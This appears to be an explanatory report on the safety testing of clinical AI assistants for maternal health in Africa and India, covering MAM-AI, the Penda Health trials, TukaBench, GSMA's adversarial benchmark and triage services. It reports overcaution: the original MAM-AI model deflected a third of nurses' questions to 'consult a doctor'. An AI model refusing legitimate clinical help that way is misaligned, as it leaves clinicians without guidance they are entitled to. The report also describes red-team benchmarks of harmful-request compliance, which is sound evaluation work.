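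The app uses a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A small model turns the nurse's question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The app compares this list with stored lists for 63,650 passages from 87 clinical guidelines and other reference documents, then puts the three closest passages into the prompt. Gemma 4 E4B, a Google model with about 4 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each, writes an answer that cites those passages. This took about 43 seconds on a high-end tablet.

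MAM-AI works only in English and is still a prototype. A funding delay stopped the planned study with nurse-midwives, so all the results come from an LLM judge's scores of answers to test questions. Ren checked the judge against physicians' labels on other models' answers, but no clinician has reviewed MAM-AI's answers.

In 32.7% of 312 cases written by nurses in Kenya, the first version responded with advice to consult a doctor instead of usable guidance. A nurse who is the most senior person on duty can do little with that advice.

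Ren rewrote the prompt to specify that the user was a trained clinician, not a patient. The new prompt required the model to give the first steps of treatment before advising a referral. The model could name standard drugs and doses if its answer included a reminder for the nurse to check them against the local protocol. In an emergency, its answer had to include immediate steps and advice to refer the patient urgently, with the reason for the referral.

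Deflection fell to 3.2%. The answers included about twice as many of the facts an expert answer should contain, but still only 28% of them. The share of potentially harmful answers rose from 12.8% to 15.7%, which could be due to chance or simply to the larger number of real answers. If none of the deflections counted as harmful, the harmful share of the remaining answers fell from 19% to 16%.

### The more helpful model was more dangerous

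Ren also tested Gemma 3n E4B, an older Google model of about the same size, and Qwen3.5-397B, an open model roughly 100 times larger that can't run on a phone. All three used the same guideline documents.

| Model | Prompt | Expert facts included | Deflected | Potentially harmful | Dangerous answers, of 312 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | Original | 14% | 32.7% | 12.8% | 0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | New | 28% | 3.2% | 15.7% | 1 |
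| Gemma 3n E4B | Original | 30% | 1.9% | 24.4% | 4 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | New | 35% | 0.6% | 31.4% | 11 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | New | 42% | 0.0% | 12.5% | 0 |

A "dangerous" answer is one that would harm the patient if the nurse followed it. For example, Gemma 3n recommended the antibiotic ceftriaxone for a jaundiced newborn, in whom it can lead to brain damage. It also recommended about a tenth of the correct penicillin dose for syphilis. Ren used Claude Opus 4.8 to review the flagged answers. It classified about 10 of Gemma 3n's 11 flagged answers as real errors and Gemma 4's only one as a false alarm, because that answer was standard first aid for a choking child. This review covered only answers that the judge had flagged, so it can't rule out dangerous ones that the judge missed.

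Ren chose Gemma 4. With the new prompt, Gemma 3n would have included 7 percentage points more of the expert facts, but also given about 10 dangerous answers and 49 more potentially harmful ones. A nurse can see that an answer is vague and look elsewhere, but when a wrong dose is stated confidently, she has no sign that she should check it.

A separate test supports the choice of Gemma 4. Ren gave each model guideline passages containing the right information for 2,989 questions and used different judges to look for claims that contradicted the passages or went beyond them. With the new prompt, Gemma 3n made such claims in 6.5% of its answers and Gemma 4 in 3.3%. No prompt eliminated the difference between the models. A prompt that asked for a more structured consultation raised the number of dangerous answers from Gemma 3n to 15, while Gemma 4 gave none.

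The cautious model may not always be the better choice. Ren calls the original version "safe but unhelpful", which suggests that the judge mostly didn't count deflection as harm. For emergencies in Hausa, Oladimeji and colleagues count a reply as harmful if it fails to convey the urgent action, even if everything in it is true. The original Gemma 4 deflected in a third of its replies, so it might look much less safe by that standard. But the new prompt removed most of these deflections, so applying the standard probably wouldn't reverse the choice between the two models.

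The new prompt assumes the reader is a nurse who can examine the patient, recognize an implausible dose and look up the local protocol. A pregnant woman texting a service like PROMPTS can't do most of that, and nobody has tested whether the same change would be safe for her.

The conflict between usefulness and safety comes largely from model size. Qwen3.5-397B included more expert facts than either small model without being more dangerous. Much of the improvement appears in models well below that size. When Ren tested Gemma 4 models without the guideline documents, harmful answers fell from 26% at 2 billion parameters to 16% at 4 billion and 6–9% at 26–33 billion, and deflection nearly disappeared. But a model that large needs a server, and a clinic with an unreliable connection would lose access when the network failed.

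Compression reduced safety much less. The 4-bit version of Gemma 4 gave harmful answers to 16.4% of the questions, compared with 15.4% for the 16-bit version. This is encouraging for anyone who needs to fit a model on a phone, but it applies only to English. Compression could do more damage in a language the model handles poorly.

Gemma 4 with the new prompt included fewer of the expert facts when it had the guideline documents (28%) than when it didn't (33%). The passages the app retrieved were usually on the right topic but didn't always contain what the nurse needed. When Ren asked how to treat a pregnant woman with "severe nausea", the app found a section on treatment, and the answer named several drugs. When the question used the condition's medical name, hyperemesis gravidarum, the app found a definition and a student exercise, and the answer recommended only "an antiemetic".

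Ren kept the documents anyway, because a nurse can check an answer that cites its source. But the app can't easily detect when the documents will mislead the model. In a test with Gemma 3n, the score for how well a passage matches the question predicted no better than chance whether the documents would improve or worsen the answer.

### An ideal doctor or the care people have

MAM-AI does badly compared with a good obstetrician, since it leaves out most of what an expert would mention. But a nurse-midwife in Zanzibar often has no obstetrician to ask. Without the system, she would have to rely on memory or search a long guideline during a birth. Supporters of such systems argue that it is fairer to compare them with these alternatives.

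The case for using these models starts from the shortage of clinicians. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly wealthy OECD countries. Care also often fails the patients who do get it. The same paper reports that about 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached the health system. A model that makes mistakes might still make fewer than the existing system, and rejecting it for falling short of an ideal standard would then leave patients with worse care.

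Some ethical guidance accepts this reasoning on the condition that the tool is compared with existing care. *Guiding principles for the responsible development of artificial intelligence tools for healthcare* tells developers to estimate a tool's value against existing practice. *Medical artificial intelligence and the right to health* goes further and argues that the human right to health might require access to medical AI, but only where evidence indicates a benefit over the status quo. Anyone making this argument for a particular model therefore has to evaluate both the model and the care it would replace.

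### What the Rwandan study compared

The study of questions from Rwandan community health workers comes fairly close to doing that. These workers are often the first people a patient sees. According to *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, they typically have limited formal clinical training and follow a national decision tree, which can miss unusual symptoms and conditions outside its scope.

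Rutunda and colleagues asked local general practitioners and senior nurses to answer the workers' questions in writing, as if they were staffing an advice line. Gemini 2 Flash outscored the general practitioners by an average of 0.83 points out of 5. The models' answers cost less than half a US cent each, compared with $5.43 for a general practitioner's.

The result is more impressive because no such advice line existed, so the models beat people with more training than a community health worker can usually consult. But the clinicians wrote short answers about patients they couldn't examine, and they lost many points for leaving things out. Graders also saw some of the clinicians' answers only in machine translation. The study didn't test whether health workers would follow the models' advice or whether patients would recover sooner.

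The evidence in Kinyarwanda comes from far fewer questions than the headline total of 5,609. Graders assessed 416 questions in English and a separate set of 108 in Kinyarwanda, which the models received and answered in that language. The researchers removed three of the Kinyarwanda questions because of unresolved disagreements, so the small drop of 0.15 points from English is based on 105 questions.

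None of these models had further training in Kinyarwanda. Three were large closed models, and the fourth was DeepSeek R1, an open model. The paper is inconsistent about DeepSeek R1, which appears in the Kinyarwanda results even though, according to the methods section, it couldn't operate natively in the language. The good result therefore comes mainly from closed models that run in a data center, and a clinic can't assume a small adapted model would match them.

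A sample of 105 is also too small to reliably detect rare dangerous errors. An error that occurs once in every 100 answers would have a 35% chance of not appearing in the sample. About 14% of the full set of questions concerned mothers and newborns, so a random sample of 105 would include only about 15 such questions.

### Benefits and harms in Kenyan clinics

Unlike the Rwandan comparison, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined clinicians' use of a model with real patients. The clinicians used GPT-4o, without any adaptation, at 16 clinics around Nairobi owned by Penda Health, a private company. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who isn't a physician but can diagnose and prescribe. The officer wrote up the case and could then press a button to get the model's comments. Physicians reviewed 1,469 such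 records.

| What the physicians found | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety concern in the clinician's first notes | 547 | 37% |
| Of these, severe or life-threatening | 137 | 9% |
| Potentially harmful advice from GPT-4o | 115 | 8% |
| Of these, a major concern | 37 | 3% |
| Risk in the notes that GPT-4o helped to reduce | 118 | 8% |
| Harmful advice that reached the final notes | 67 | 5% |

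The first and third rows aren't directly comparable, although they make the model look almost five times as safe as the clinician. GPT-4o commented on notes that a clinician had already written, without seeing the patients, and the physicians asked different questions about its advice than about the notes.

The last two rows are more informative because they describe changes to patients' care. The advice reduced a risk in 118 records, and clinicians followed harmful advice, fully or partly, in 67, so more patients probably gained than lost. Follow-up reviews found no injuries from the harmful advice.

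The balance could have been much better, because clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the helpful advice, as Agweyu and colleagues calculate. They don't know why. Part of the explanation may be that the model sometimes agreed with an error already in the notes, so a clinician who kept the original plan could appear to have followed harmful advice. A later audit of the 37 major cases found that most were omissions of this or a similar kind, and that many were matters of judgment.

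The review had no comparison group, so it can't show how the same patients would have fared without the model. The later trial by Agweyu and colleagues created one by randomly assigning 103 clinical officers in the same clinics to work with or without a version of the tool that gave advice automatically. It enrolled 9,691 patients. The control group received the care that Penda's patients would have had anyway, so the trial properly compares the tool with available care.

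Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial didn't establish a benefit. Clinicians with the tool wrote better notes and chose more suitable treatments. Reviewers found no sign that the tool had caused serious harm, but the trial was too small to compare rare harms. Detecting modest differences in deaths or hospital admissions would have required more than 100,000 patients.

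The Kenyan evidence therefore gives some support to the available-care argument, because it shows that a model can catch clinicians' errors. It doesn't yet show that patients end up healthier. *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence for Public Health Systems in Africa* found no randomized evaluation in Africa in which an AI tool improved patients' health. It also notes that simple text messages reach most phone owners, and argues that health systems should weigh AI against expanding proven, cheaper measures.

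*Building health systems capable of leveraging AI* objects to treating AI as a direct fix for weak health systems, because this ignores the material conditions that care depends on. Correctly telling a woman to go to the hospital doesn't help her if she has no transport. Penda's clinics had laboratories, medical supplies and reliable software, so its clinicians could act on good advice. Results from a rural clinic without these could be quite different.

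### An average can hide harm in one language

A new service could benefit patients on average and still leave some groups worse off. Suppose existing care gives harmful advice to 10% of patients, whatever their language, and a new service replaces it for 900 people who write in English and 100 who write in Hausa. Suppose also that the model's advice is harmful 5% of the time in English and 38% of the time in Hausa, as the first rater found for the small local models in the Hausa study.

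| | Harmed under existing care | Harmed with the model |
|---|---|---|
| 900 English speakers | 90 | 45 |
| 100 Hausa speakers | 10 | 38 |
| Everyone | 100 | 83 |

The total falls by 17%, so the developer could truthfully report that the service is safer than existing care, even though it is almost four times as dangerous for Hausa speakers. If the developer tested only in English, nobody would know about this harm, and the available-care argument would appear to justify a service that makes one group's care worse. The argument works only if someone has measured the model and the existing care for the same people in the same language. Neither Kenyan study reported results by language, HelpMum's questions were probably all in English, and the Kinyarwanda results come from unadapted models.

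A defender of the service might reply that delay also causes harm, because Hausa speakers would wait for advice that English speakers already receive. This is a serious point where the alternative is no advice at all. But no advice can be better than bad advice, such as telling a patient to stop tuberculosis treatment early. The service can also replace clinic care, because a mother who would have gone to the clinic may stay home after a reassuring text.

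Testing a language before launch is also fairly cheap. Rutunda and colleagues paid senior doctors about $9.17 for each question and answer they graded, so having one doctor grade 500 answers would cost around $4,600. But a health system can't afford to have doctors check every answer after launch. Rutunda and colleagues estimate that this would cost more than $13 million a year in Rwanda, even at a tenth of the $9.17 rate and with each of the country's roughly 60,000 community health workers asking only one question per working day.

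A developer doesn't have to launch in every language at once. Ren withdrew MAM-AI's Swahili prompt because nobody had evaluated it, although this leaves nurses in a Swahili-speaking region with a tool that works only in English.

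## What current safety tests miss

In *TukaBench*, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) sent harmful requests in six African languages to five large models. An LLM judge classed 66% of the answers as refusals. Native speakers who read the answers to 50 of the requests classed 35% as refusals. Either the 50 requests were unusually hard or the judge mistook many answers for refusals, and probably both are true. A safety test can also go wrong before grading, when researchers choose the languages, translate or write the questions, or decide which copy of the model to test.

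### Which languages have a test

Most African languages have no safety test. Lemofouet and colleagues searched three research databases, found about 1,500 records and kept 50 studies of safety in low-resource languages. They list only three benchmarks for African languages: Faruna's 14 requests in each of four Nigerian languages, UbuntuGuard for guard models, and Uhura, which tests truthfulness. Their review covers only studies published in English and misses some recent work. Including tests the review doesn't list, at least 15 of the more than 2,000 African languages have some kind of safety test.

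Azime and colleagues graded 58 African languages on how ready they are for one. They rated 15 as fully ready, 10 as mostly ready and 33 as emerging, and concluded that the rest need more basic work first. The grades depend on how much web text a language has, how well Google's Gemini translates into it, how many people speak it, and whether it is spoken in a country with a national AI policy, which 12 of 54 African countries have.

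These grades measure whether someone could build a safety test in a language, not whether models are safe in it. Somali is graded "fully ready", but Llama-3.1-8B refused only 7% of harmful requests in Somali.

The grades also don't reliably predict where building a test will be easy. Azime and colleagues rate Tumbuka, a language of Malawi and Zambia, as mostly ready and Ewe, a language of Ghana and Togo, as emerging. When Abdullahi and colleagues ran UbuntuGuard's safety rules through Google Translate, an automatic quality check gave the Ewe rules an average of 95% and the Tumbuka rules 0%. The researchers kept Ewe and dropped Tumbuka. No Tumbuka speaker looked at the translations, so the quality check may have been wrong.

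The same check removed most test cases from some languages that stayed in the benchmark. Swahili kept all 435 of its cases, but Igbo kept 98 of 388 and Chichewa 39 of 144. With 39 cases, a measured error rate of 44% is compatible with a true rate between about 29% and 59%. The remaining cases were also the easiest to translate.

These tests also have gaps in subject matter that a count of languages doesn't show. Most measure refusals or guard models, and the Hausa test that Oladimeji and colleagues graded against Nigeria's treatment guidelines has only 12 questions.

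### Translated questions

Most multilingual safety tests are translated from English, and Du and colleagues found that the choice of translator can change the score. They used a reading comprehension test and a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Both already had human translations, and an LLM translated the English questions again. Twenty-five models answered the questions in English and in both translations.

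| Average accuracy | English | LLM translation | Human translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 98.8% | 97.7% | 94.1% |
| Sentence inference | 91.2% | 87.1% | 81.2% |

The models scored higher on the LLM translation than on the human translation in all 23 combinations of test and language, and 12 of the differences were statistically significant. On the Tamil reading test, the models scored 15.3 points lower than in English with the human translation, but only 6.2 points lower with the LLM translation.

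A developer who used only the LLM translation would therefore miss about 60% of the gap. Du and colleagues suggest that LLM translations stay close to the English wording, which makes them easier for the models. They didn't test this explanation, and mistakes in the human translations could also have lowered the scores. But someone writing in Tamil doesn't start from an English sentence, so the human translation probably better predicts how a model will handle real messages.

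This can also distort comparisons between languages. Accuracy on the safety tasks fell by 15 points in Swahili but only 5 in Tamil, which makes the models look much more reliable in Tamil. However, people translated the Swahili toxicity questions, while an LLM translated the Tamil ones. On the human-translated toxicity test alone, accuracy in Swahili fell by 37 points.

A developer can't fix the problem by subtracting a few points from every score, because a bad translation can also make a question harder or change its meaning. The comparison covered only one LLM translator and two tests, neither of which was about safety. The models had 26 to 57 billion parameters, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a model small enough to run on a phone.

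Commercial LLMs often refuse to translate harmful requests. For TukaBench, Akinode and colleagues used Google Translate for most languages and an open model for Yoruba, whose accent marks Google Translate doesn't reliably preserve. Two native speakers per language then corrected the translations. The corrected versions may still follow the English phrasing, so TukaBench could also understate the gap.

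### Harms that English questions leave out

Even a perfect translation keeps the subject of the English request. TukaBench tests how much this matters by changing the language and the content separately. It starts with 100 harmful English requests from JailbreakBench. One version only translates them. In another, native speakers first moved each request to an African setting, so that a request about cheating in online exams became one about cheating in Uganda's national school exams. People in Nigeria also wrote 343 new requests based on harms documented in Africa, such as election disinformation and scams run through religious channels. Translators adapted the places and institutions for each language.

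The table gives the compliance rates of two open models, according to the LLM judge.

| Model | Content of the requests | English | Swahili | Hausa | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Original | 7% | 9% | 9% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Moved to an African setting | 21% | 21% | 16% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Written in Nigeria | 23% | 25% | 20% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | Original | 0% | 8% | 14% | 30% |
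| DeepSeek-3.2 | Moved to an African setting | 12% | 12% | 13% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | Written in Nigeria | 22% | 15% | 15% | 15% |

Llama complied with 9% of the original requests when they were translated into Swahili, almost the same as in English. A test that used only these translations would have missed that its compliance rate more than doubled when the requests had African content. The same happened in English, so the content must explain much of the rise. A developer could find part of this problem by testing local content in English, without paying for translation.

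The effect wasn't universal. DeepSeek complied with only half as many of the Nigerian-written requests in Yoruba as of the original ones. But its off-target answers rose from 17% to 34%, so poor comprehension probably explains much of this apparent improvement.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Moving a request to a new setting sometimes made it milder. The original exam request is for a guide to cheating, while the Ugandan one is about the tactics schools use to cheat, which a parent or journalist might also ask about, so answering it may be reasonable. Akinode and colleagues also discarded Nigerian-written requests that GPT-5.2 easily refused, so the remaining ones are harder by design.

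Local content matters for health questions too. One of the expert questions behind UbuntuGuard is about beliefs among young Nigerian smokers that their age protects them from harm and that some ways of smoking are safe. A benchmark translated from English is unlikely to include these beliefs. The question itself is harmless, so the danger is that a model will agree with the beliefs, and a test that only checks for refusals wouldn't detect that.

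Single-language tests also miss how models respond to messages that mix languages, which many people write. TukaBench includes requests that combine English with an African language. Models gave fewer off-target answers to these than to requests in the African language alone. Compliance rose for some combinations of model and language and fell for others, so results in pure Yoruba may not apply to someone who mixes Yoruba and English.

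### Judges that agree with doctors but miss failures

Grading thousands of benchmark answers by hand is expensive, so researchers usually have an LLM do it. Ren compared five LLM judges with physicians before choosing one for MAM-AI, the English-language assistant for nurse-midwives. The judges graded 6,853 cases that physicians had already labeled. Each case pairs an answer with one criterion, such as "advises urgent care", and the judge decides whether the answer meets it.

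| Judge | Agreed with physicians overall | Recognized criteria that were met | Recognized criteria that were not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "met" | 85.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.7% | 96.3% | 44.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.6% | 84.0% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 70.1% | 81.9% |

Llama 4 agreed with the physicians most often but missed more than half of the failures. This is possible because failures were rare. Where the physicians agreed among themselves, 85.2% of the criteria were met, so

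$$\text{overall agreement} = 0.852 \times \text{met recognized} + 0.148 \times \text{not met recognized}$$

A judge that approved everything would find no failures but still score 85.2%, higher than two of the three real judges in the table.

The choice of judge can therefore greatly change how safe a model appears. If a model's answers actually failed 20% of the criteria, and the judges made errors at the same rates as in Ren's comparison, the measured failure rate would be 12% with Llama 4 as the judge, 26% with gpt-oss-120b and 40% with GPT-5.

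Ren chose gpt-oss-120b as the judge, whose overall share of "met" verdicts was closest to the physicians'. But it then failed Ren's checks on a different task, which was to find claims that a source document didn't support. It counted refusals and omissions as invented claims, so Ren used other models for that task. The counts of harmful and dangerous answers from MAM-AI came from a four-level safety scale. Ren didn't compare the judge with physicians on that scale, so those counts are less certain than the judge's agreement with physicians on the criteria might suggest.

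### Judges reading African languages

An LLM judge has to understand the answer it is grading, which is harder in a language with little training data. In TukaBench, three native speakers of each language labeled each answer refused, complied or off target, and the researchers took the majority label. The table shows how often three LLM judges chose that label.

| Language | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 3.5 | Claude Opus 5 |
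|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 80% | 75% | 72% |
| Hausa | 70% | 76% | 74% |
| Chichewa | 66% | 71% | 68% |
| Yoruba | 61% | 67% | 69% |
| Igbo | 58% | 65% | 67% |
| Amharic | 57% | 63% | 60% |

The newer judges did better than GPT-4.1 in five languages but worse in Swahili, so a stronger judge helps only somewhat. The figures also exclude answers on which all three native speakers disagreed, which were probably the hardest to grade.

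The judge's mistakes may make models look safer than they are. The next table compares GPT-4.1's labels for all the harmful requests with the native speakers' labels for their sample of 50, averaged over the six languages.

| Model | Refused, judge | Refused, native speakers | Complied, judge | Complied, native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 83% | 52% | 9% | 26% |
| Grok-4 | 79% | 53% | 9% | 20% |
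| DeepSeek-3.2 | 61% | 25% | 19% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 22% | 24% | 47% |
| Grok-3 | 46% | 23% | 32% | 41% |

For every model, native speakers found fewer refusals and more compliance in a sample of 50 requests than the judge found in the full set. Akinode and colleagues don't give the judge's totals for the same 50 requests, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the judge. The judge and the native speakers disagreed on about 35% of the sample. Those disagreements could explain the whole 31-point difference in refusals only if nearly all of them were answers that the judge wrongly labeled as refusals. That is unlikely, so the sample was probably also harder than the full set.

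*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) notes that LLM judges often overestimate performance in these languages and that many studies rely on a single judge.

Judges seem to do better in some other languages. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, 18 bilingual people checked 3,000 of GPT-4o's labels. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, averaged 0.63 across the languages. In TukaBench, GPT-4.1's overall agreement with native speakers was 65%. The native speakers used their three labels about equally often, so chance agreement would be about one third and kappa roughly 0.48. Some South Asian languages have far more digital text than Igbo or Amharic, which may explain part of the difference.

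### Testing a different copy of the model

A test result applies to the system tested, which is often not the system people will use. TukaBench tested open models with at least 27 billion parameters through an online service. None of them is an African adaptation such as N-ATLaS or UlizaLlama. A clinic might use a much smaller model that one developer has retrained, another has compressed, and a third has given a new prompt and a set of documents.

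Any of these changes can affect safety in ways an English test may miss. For example, fine-tuning on Portuguese data made Gemma-3-4B much more compliant in Portuguese but not in English. Compression barely changed Ren's English results, but it made Swahili answers worse when Nikkumbh and colleagues tested a different model. The two studies also used different questions and graders, so they don't prove that compression does more damage in Swahili than in English.

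The prompt matters as well. A test of MAM-AI with its old prompt would have described a much more evasive assistant.

Even the chip a model runs on can affect its output. When Ren ran MAM-AI's model on a tablet's graphics processor, prompts longer than about 5,000 tokens made it produce an endless string of asterisks. The same prompt worked on the tablet's main processor, which calculates at higher precision. Ren prevented the failure by limiting the context to 4,096 tokens, but a test on a server might never have revealed it.

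This limit could be a bigger problem in other languages. If MAM-AI's model needed about twice as many tokens for a Somali word as for an English one, as the models Dahir tested did, a Somali version could fit only about half as many words of guidelines and conversation.

Testing a stand-in can still be useful if someone checks that it behaves like the real system. Ren ran most of the tests on a server, then repeated some on the tablet without the guideline documents. For the Kenyan cases, 19.2% of the tablet's answers were harmful, compared with 20.8% of the server's. The server results therefore seem a fair guide to that tablet, though Ren didn't test the cheaper devices that nurses are more likely to have.

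Testing every possible system isn't practical. N-ATLaS works in four languages and has six compressed versions on Hugging Face, which makes 24 combinations of language and version, not counting different prompts. A developer can test the combination a service will use, but has to repeat the test when any part of it changes.

### Tests chosen because a model failed them

Another safety benchmark for African languages comes from GSMA, the trade association for mobile operators, and Zindi, a platform for data science competitions. According to GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*, 320 participants submitted more than 42,000 attempts to make models behave unsafely. The organizers removed duplicates, had several LLM judges grade the rest, and kept the 4,216 attempts that reliably caused a failure. About a third of these tests are in Swahili, 22% in Hausa and 14% in Yoruba.

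Unsafe medical advice makes up 7.7% of the benchmark, or about 325 tests. If these are spread across languages like the rest, about 70 are in Hausa, far more than the 12 questions in Oladimeji and colleagues' study. The benchmark also draws on the local knowledge of hundreds of people. A developer could run it before and after adapting a model to see whether old failures are gone or new ones have appeared.

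The benchmark can't measure how often a model fails in ordinary use, because the organizers kept only tests that had already made a model fail. Suppose one model fails in one conversation out of ten and another in one out of 10,000. Enough participants could find 4,216 reliable failures in either. The organizers kept about 10% of attempts, but that isn't a failure rate either, because they also rejected attempts that were duplicates, too trivial or badly labeled.

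The selection also makes it hard to compare models. A model the participants didn't target will tend to look safer than one they did, because nobody chose the tests for its weaknesses. Some of the failures may be grading errors. GSMA describes checks by LLM judges but doesn't mention any by native speakers or clinicians, and the judges in TukaBench disagreed with native speakers on about 40% of Amharic answers.

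For a health service, the biggest limitation is that participants were trying to make the models fail. The service needs to know how often its model gives a wrong dose in reply to an ordinary question, such as a mother asking how much malaria medicine to give her child. Estimating that requires a random sample of real users' messages.

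## How local validation is done

Local validation means testing the exact system people will use, in their language, on the kinds of messages they send, and against their country's medical guidelines. PROMPTS, Jacaranda Health's text-message service for mothers, receives about 15,000 messages a day. Two services in India have published more about how they test their systems.

### PROMPTS in Kenya

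Jacaranda set up PROMPTS to send pregnant women appointment reminders, and the women began texting back with questions. According to NPR's *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026), the service now works with public clinics in 24 Kenyan counties. It accepts messages in English, Swahili and Sheng, a Nairobi dialect that mixes the two.

AI4D's *Revolutionizing Maternal Healthcare with AI* describes how software first sorts each message into one of more than 30 categories. The software flags about 7% of messages as potentially urgent. These bypass the answering model and go to a special queue, where a nurse can read the mother's earlier questions and call her. AWS (2025), the Amazon business that hosts PROMPTS, describes a woman with a history of stillbirth who reported severe headaches and blurred vision. The software flagged her message, the help desk urged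 her to get care immediately, and she later gave birth to a healthy baby.

The model answers about 70% of questions, mostly routine ones about topics such as diet and exercise. Nurses answer the other 30%, which the Rockefeller Foundation describes as urgent or particularly complex. A support worker sees the text of each message but not the sender's name or contact details, according to IDRC, a Canadian research funder.

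If these shares still hold at 15,000 questions a day, about 1,050 messages are urgent and 4,500 go to nurses. Jacaranda employs 18 nurses to cover day and night. Even if all 18 worked every day, each would have 250 messages per eight-hour shift, or less than two minutes per message. The nurses also audit the model's answers, but the model would send about 10,500 a day, far too many for them to read.

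Jacaranda therefore automates part of the checking. The conference paper *Demo* describes an "automated auditor" that continuously assesses answers from UlizaMama, a Llama 3 model adapted for maternal health. The paper's abstract gives no error rates. If the auditor is itself a language model, it may misjudge Swahili answers, as other LLM judges do.

The main published results concern whether PROMPTS helps mothers, not whether its answers are safe. Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Impact of a Digital Health Platform on Maternal and Newborn Care* describes a randomized evaluation that measured the knowledge and behavior of 6,139 women at 40 health facilities. AWS reports a 20% rise in prenatal visits. AI4D reports that 90% of the high-risk cases PROMPTS flags receive timely hospital care, but that figure excludes emergencies the software didn't flag. A policy researcher asked NPR whether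 anyone would notice if the system treated an urgent message as routine. None of these accounts says how often PROMPTS misses urgent cases.

PROMPTS launched in the Nigerian state of Kano in March 2026, in Hausa and English, with a target of 25,000 mothers. eHealth Africa (2026) announced the launch jointly with Jacaranda. The Kenyan results don't show how well the service recognizes an emergency in Hausa.

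### Emergency triage at Noora Health

Noora Health, a nonprofit, runs a WhatsApp service in India whose nurses answer more than 50,000 medical questions a month. The AI only flags emergencies and never writes to patients. Because nurses handle every message, they can catch an emergency the software missed, whereas in PROMPTS the model may already have answered the message.

*Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) compares several versions of this software. The original gave a language model a list of danger signs and asked it whether a message was an emergency. The second gave the model 231 rules written by the clinicians. For example, reduced fetal movement is an emergency in the second or third trimester but not in the first. In the version Noora now uses, the model only picks out symptoms and details such as the trimester,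 and ordinary software applies the rules.

The test used 427 real messages, 147 of them emergencies. These counts follow from the published rates:

| Version | Emergencies caught | Emergencies missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of danger signs | 83 | 64 | 44 |
| Rules in the prompt | 123 | 24 | 87 |
| Rules applied by software | 119 | 28 | 73 |

Writing down the clinicians' rules produced most of the improvement. Applying them in software made no clear difference to accuracy, but it lets clinicians see whether a mistake came from the translation, the symptoms, the patient's details or a rule. Noora uses Gemini 2.5 Flash, a closed model, so an open model in Swahili could do much worse with the same rules.

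### Staged testing of MATRI

MATRI, which also runs on WhatsApp, answers questions about pregnancy in English, Hindi and Assamese. It screens for danger twice. Before the model answers, software compares the message with fixed patterns and 22 descriptions of emergencies. The model must then label its own answer by urgency. If either check finds an emergency, the user gets a message that experts wrote in advance.

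Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *MATRI*, tested the parts separately before testing the whole.

| Stage | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | 150 expert-written patient profiles, turned into messages in three languages | Caught 239 of 270 cases needing care |
| Document search | 100 synthetic questions | Useful passage in the top 10 for 88 |
| Full answers, LLM judge | 781 real questions | Triage improved correctness |
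| Expert review | 59 answers and 17 triage decisions | 15 of the 17 decisions correct |
| Randomized pilot | 29,999 users | 1.57 times as many messages as with the older system |

The triage stage caught 91% of the cases needing care in English, 89% in Hindi and 86% in Assamese. With 90 such cases per language, those differences could be due to chance. MATRI missed none of the 45 immediate emergencies in English, one in Hindi and three in Assamese. It recognized another 14 emergencies as needing care but rated them less urgent than they were.

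Testing full answers revealed a problem that the triage score did not show. The emergency messages were at first only in English, so MATRI could correctly detect a hemorrhage that a woman described in Assamese and then reply in a language she might not read.

The pilot measured how much people used MATRI, and Jha and colleagues state that this doesn't show that health improved. More use can increase harm if the answers are bad.

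### Fixing the version and the language

These services and the studies described earlier provide examples of each validation step, but none has published results for every step. The first step is to freeze the exact version to be deployed, including the model, its compression, the prompt and any documents.

Ren did this for MAM-AI, the offline assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar. The guideline collection has a version number, and every document in it has a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so a tester can confirm that the app uses the same guidelines as the version Ren evaluated.

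Jha and colleagues ran their controlled tests of MATRI with GPT-4-Turbo, which experts had rated above two open models, but launched the service with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the triage test, 160 of the 263 decisions to escalate came from a check that runs after the model answers and relies partly on the model's own label. The published detection rate may therefore not hold for the launched service.

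Validation also covers only the language tested. An earlier version of MAM-AI had a prompt for both English and Swahili, but Ren withdrew it on the principle that a safety-critical prompt can't ship in a language in which nobody has evaluated it. The app's models are multilingual, so it might well have produced plausible Swahili. Ren's requirements for field use include a validated Swahili version, a review of the answers by clinicians, and a study with nurse-midwives.

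### Writing the questions and grading the answers

The next step is to collect questions in the local language from the people who will ask them. Rutunda and colleagues got theirs from community health workers in four Rwandan districts, and Noora used messages that patients had sent. The questions should keep their original spelling. Many Indians type Hindi or Telugu in the Roman alphabet, and Jagga and colleagues cite a finding from *Script Gap* (2025) that romanized text can lower triage scores by up to 24 F1 points. A test in carefully edited Swahili could similarly miss problems with Sheng.

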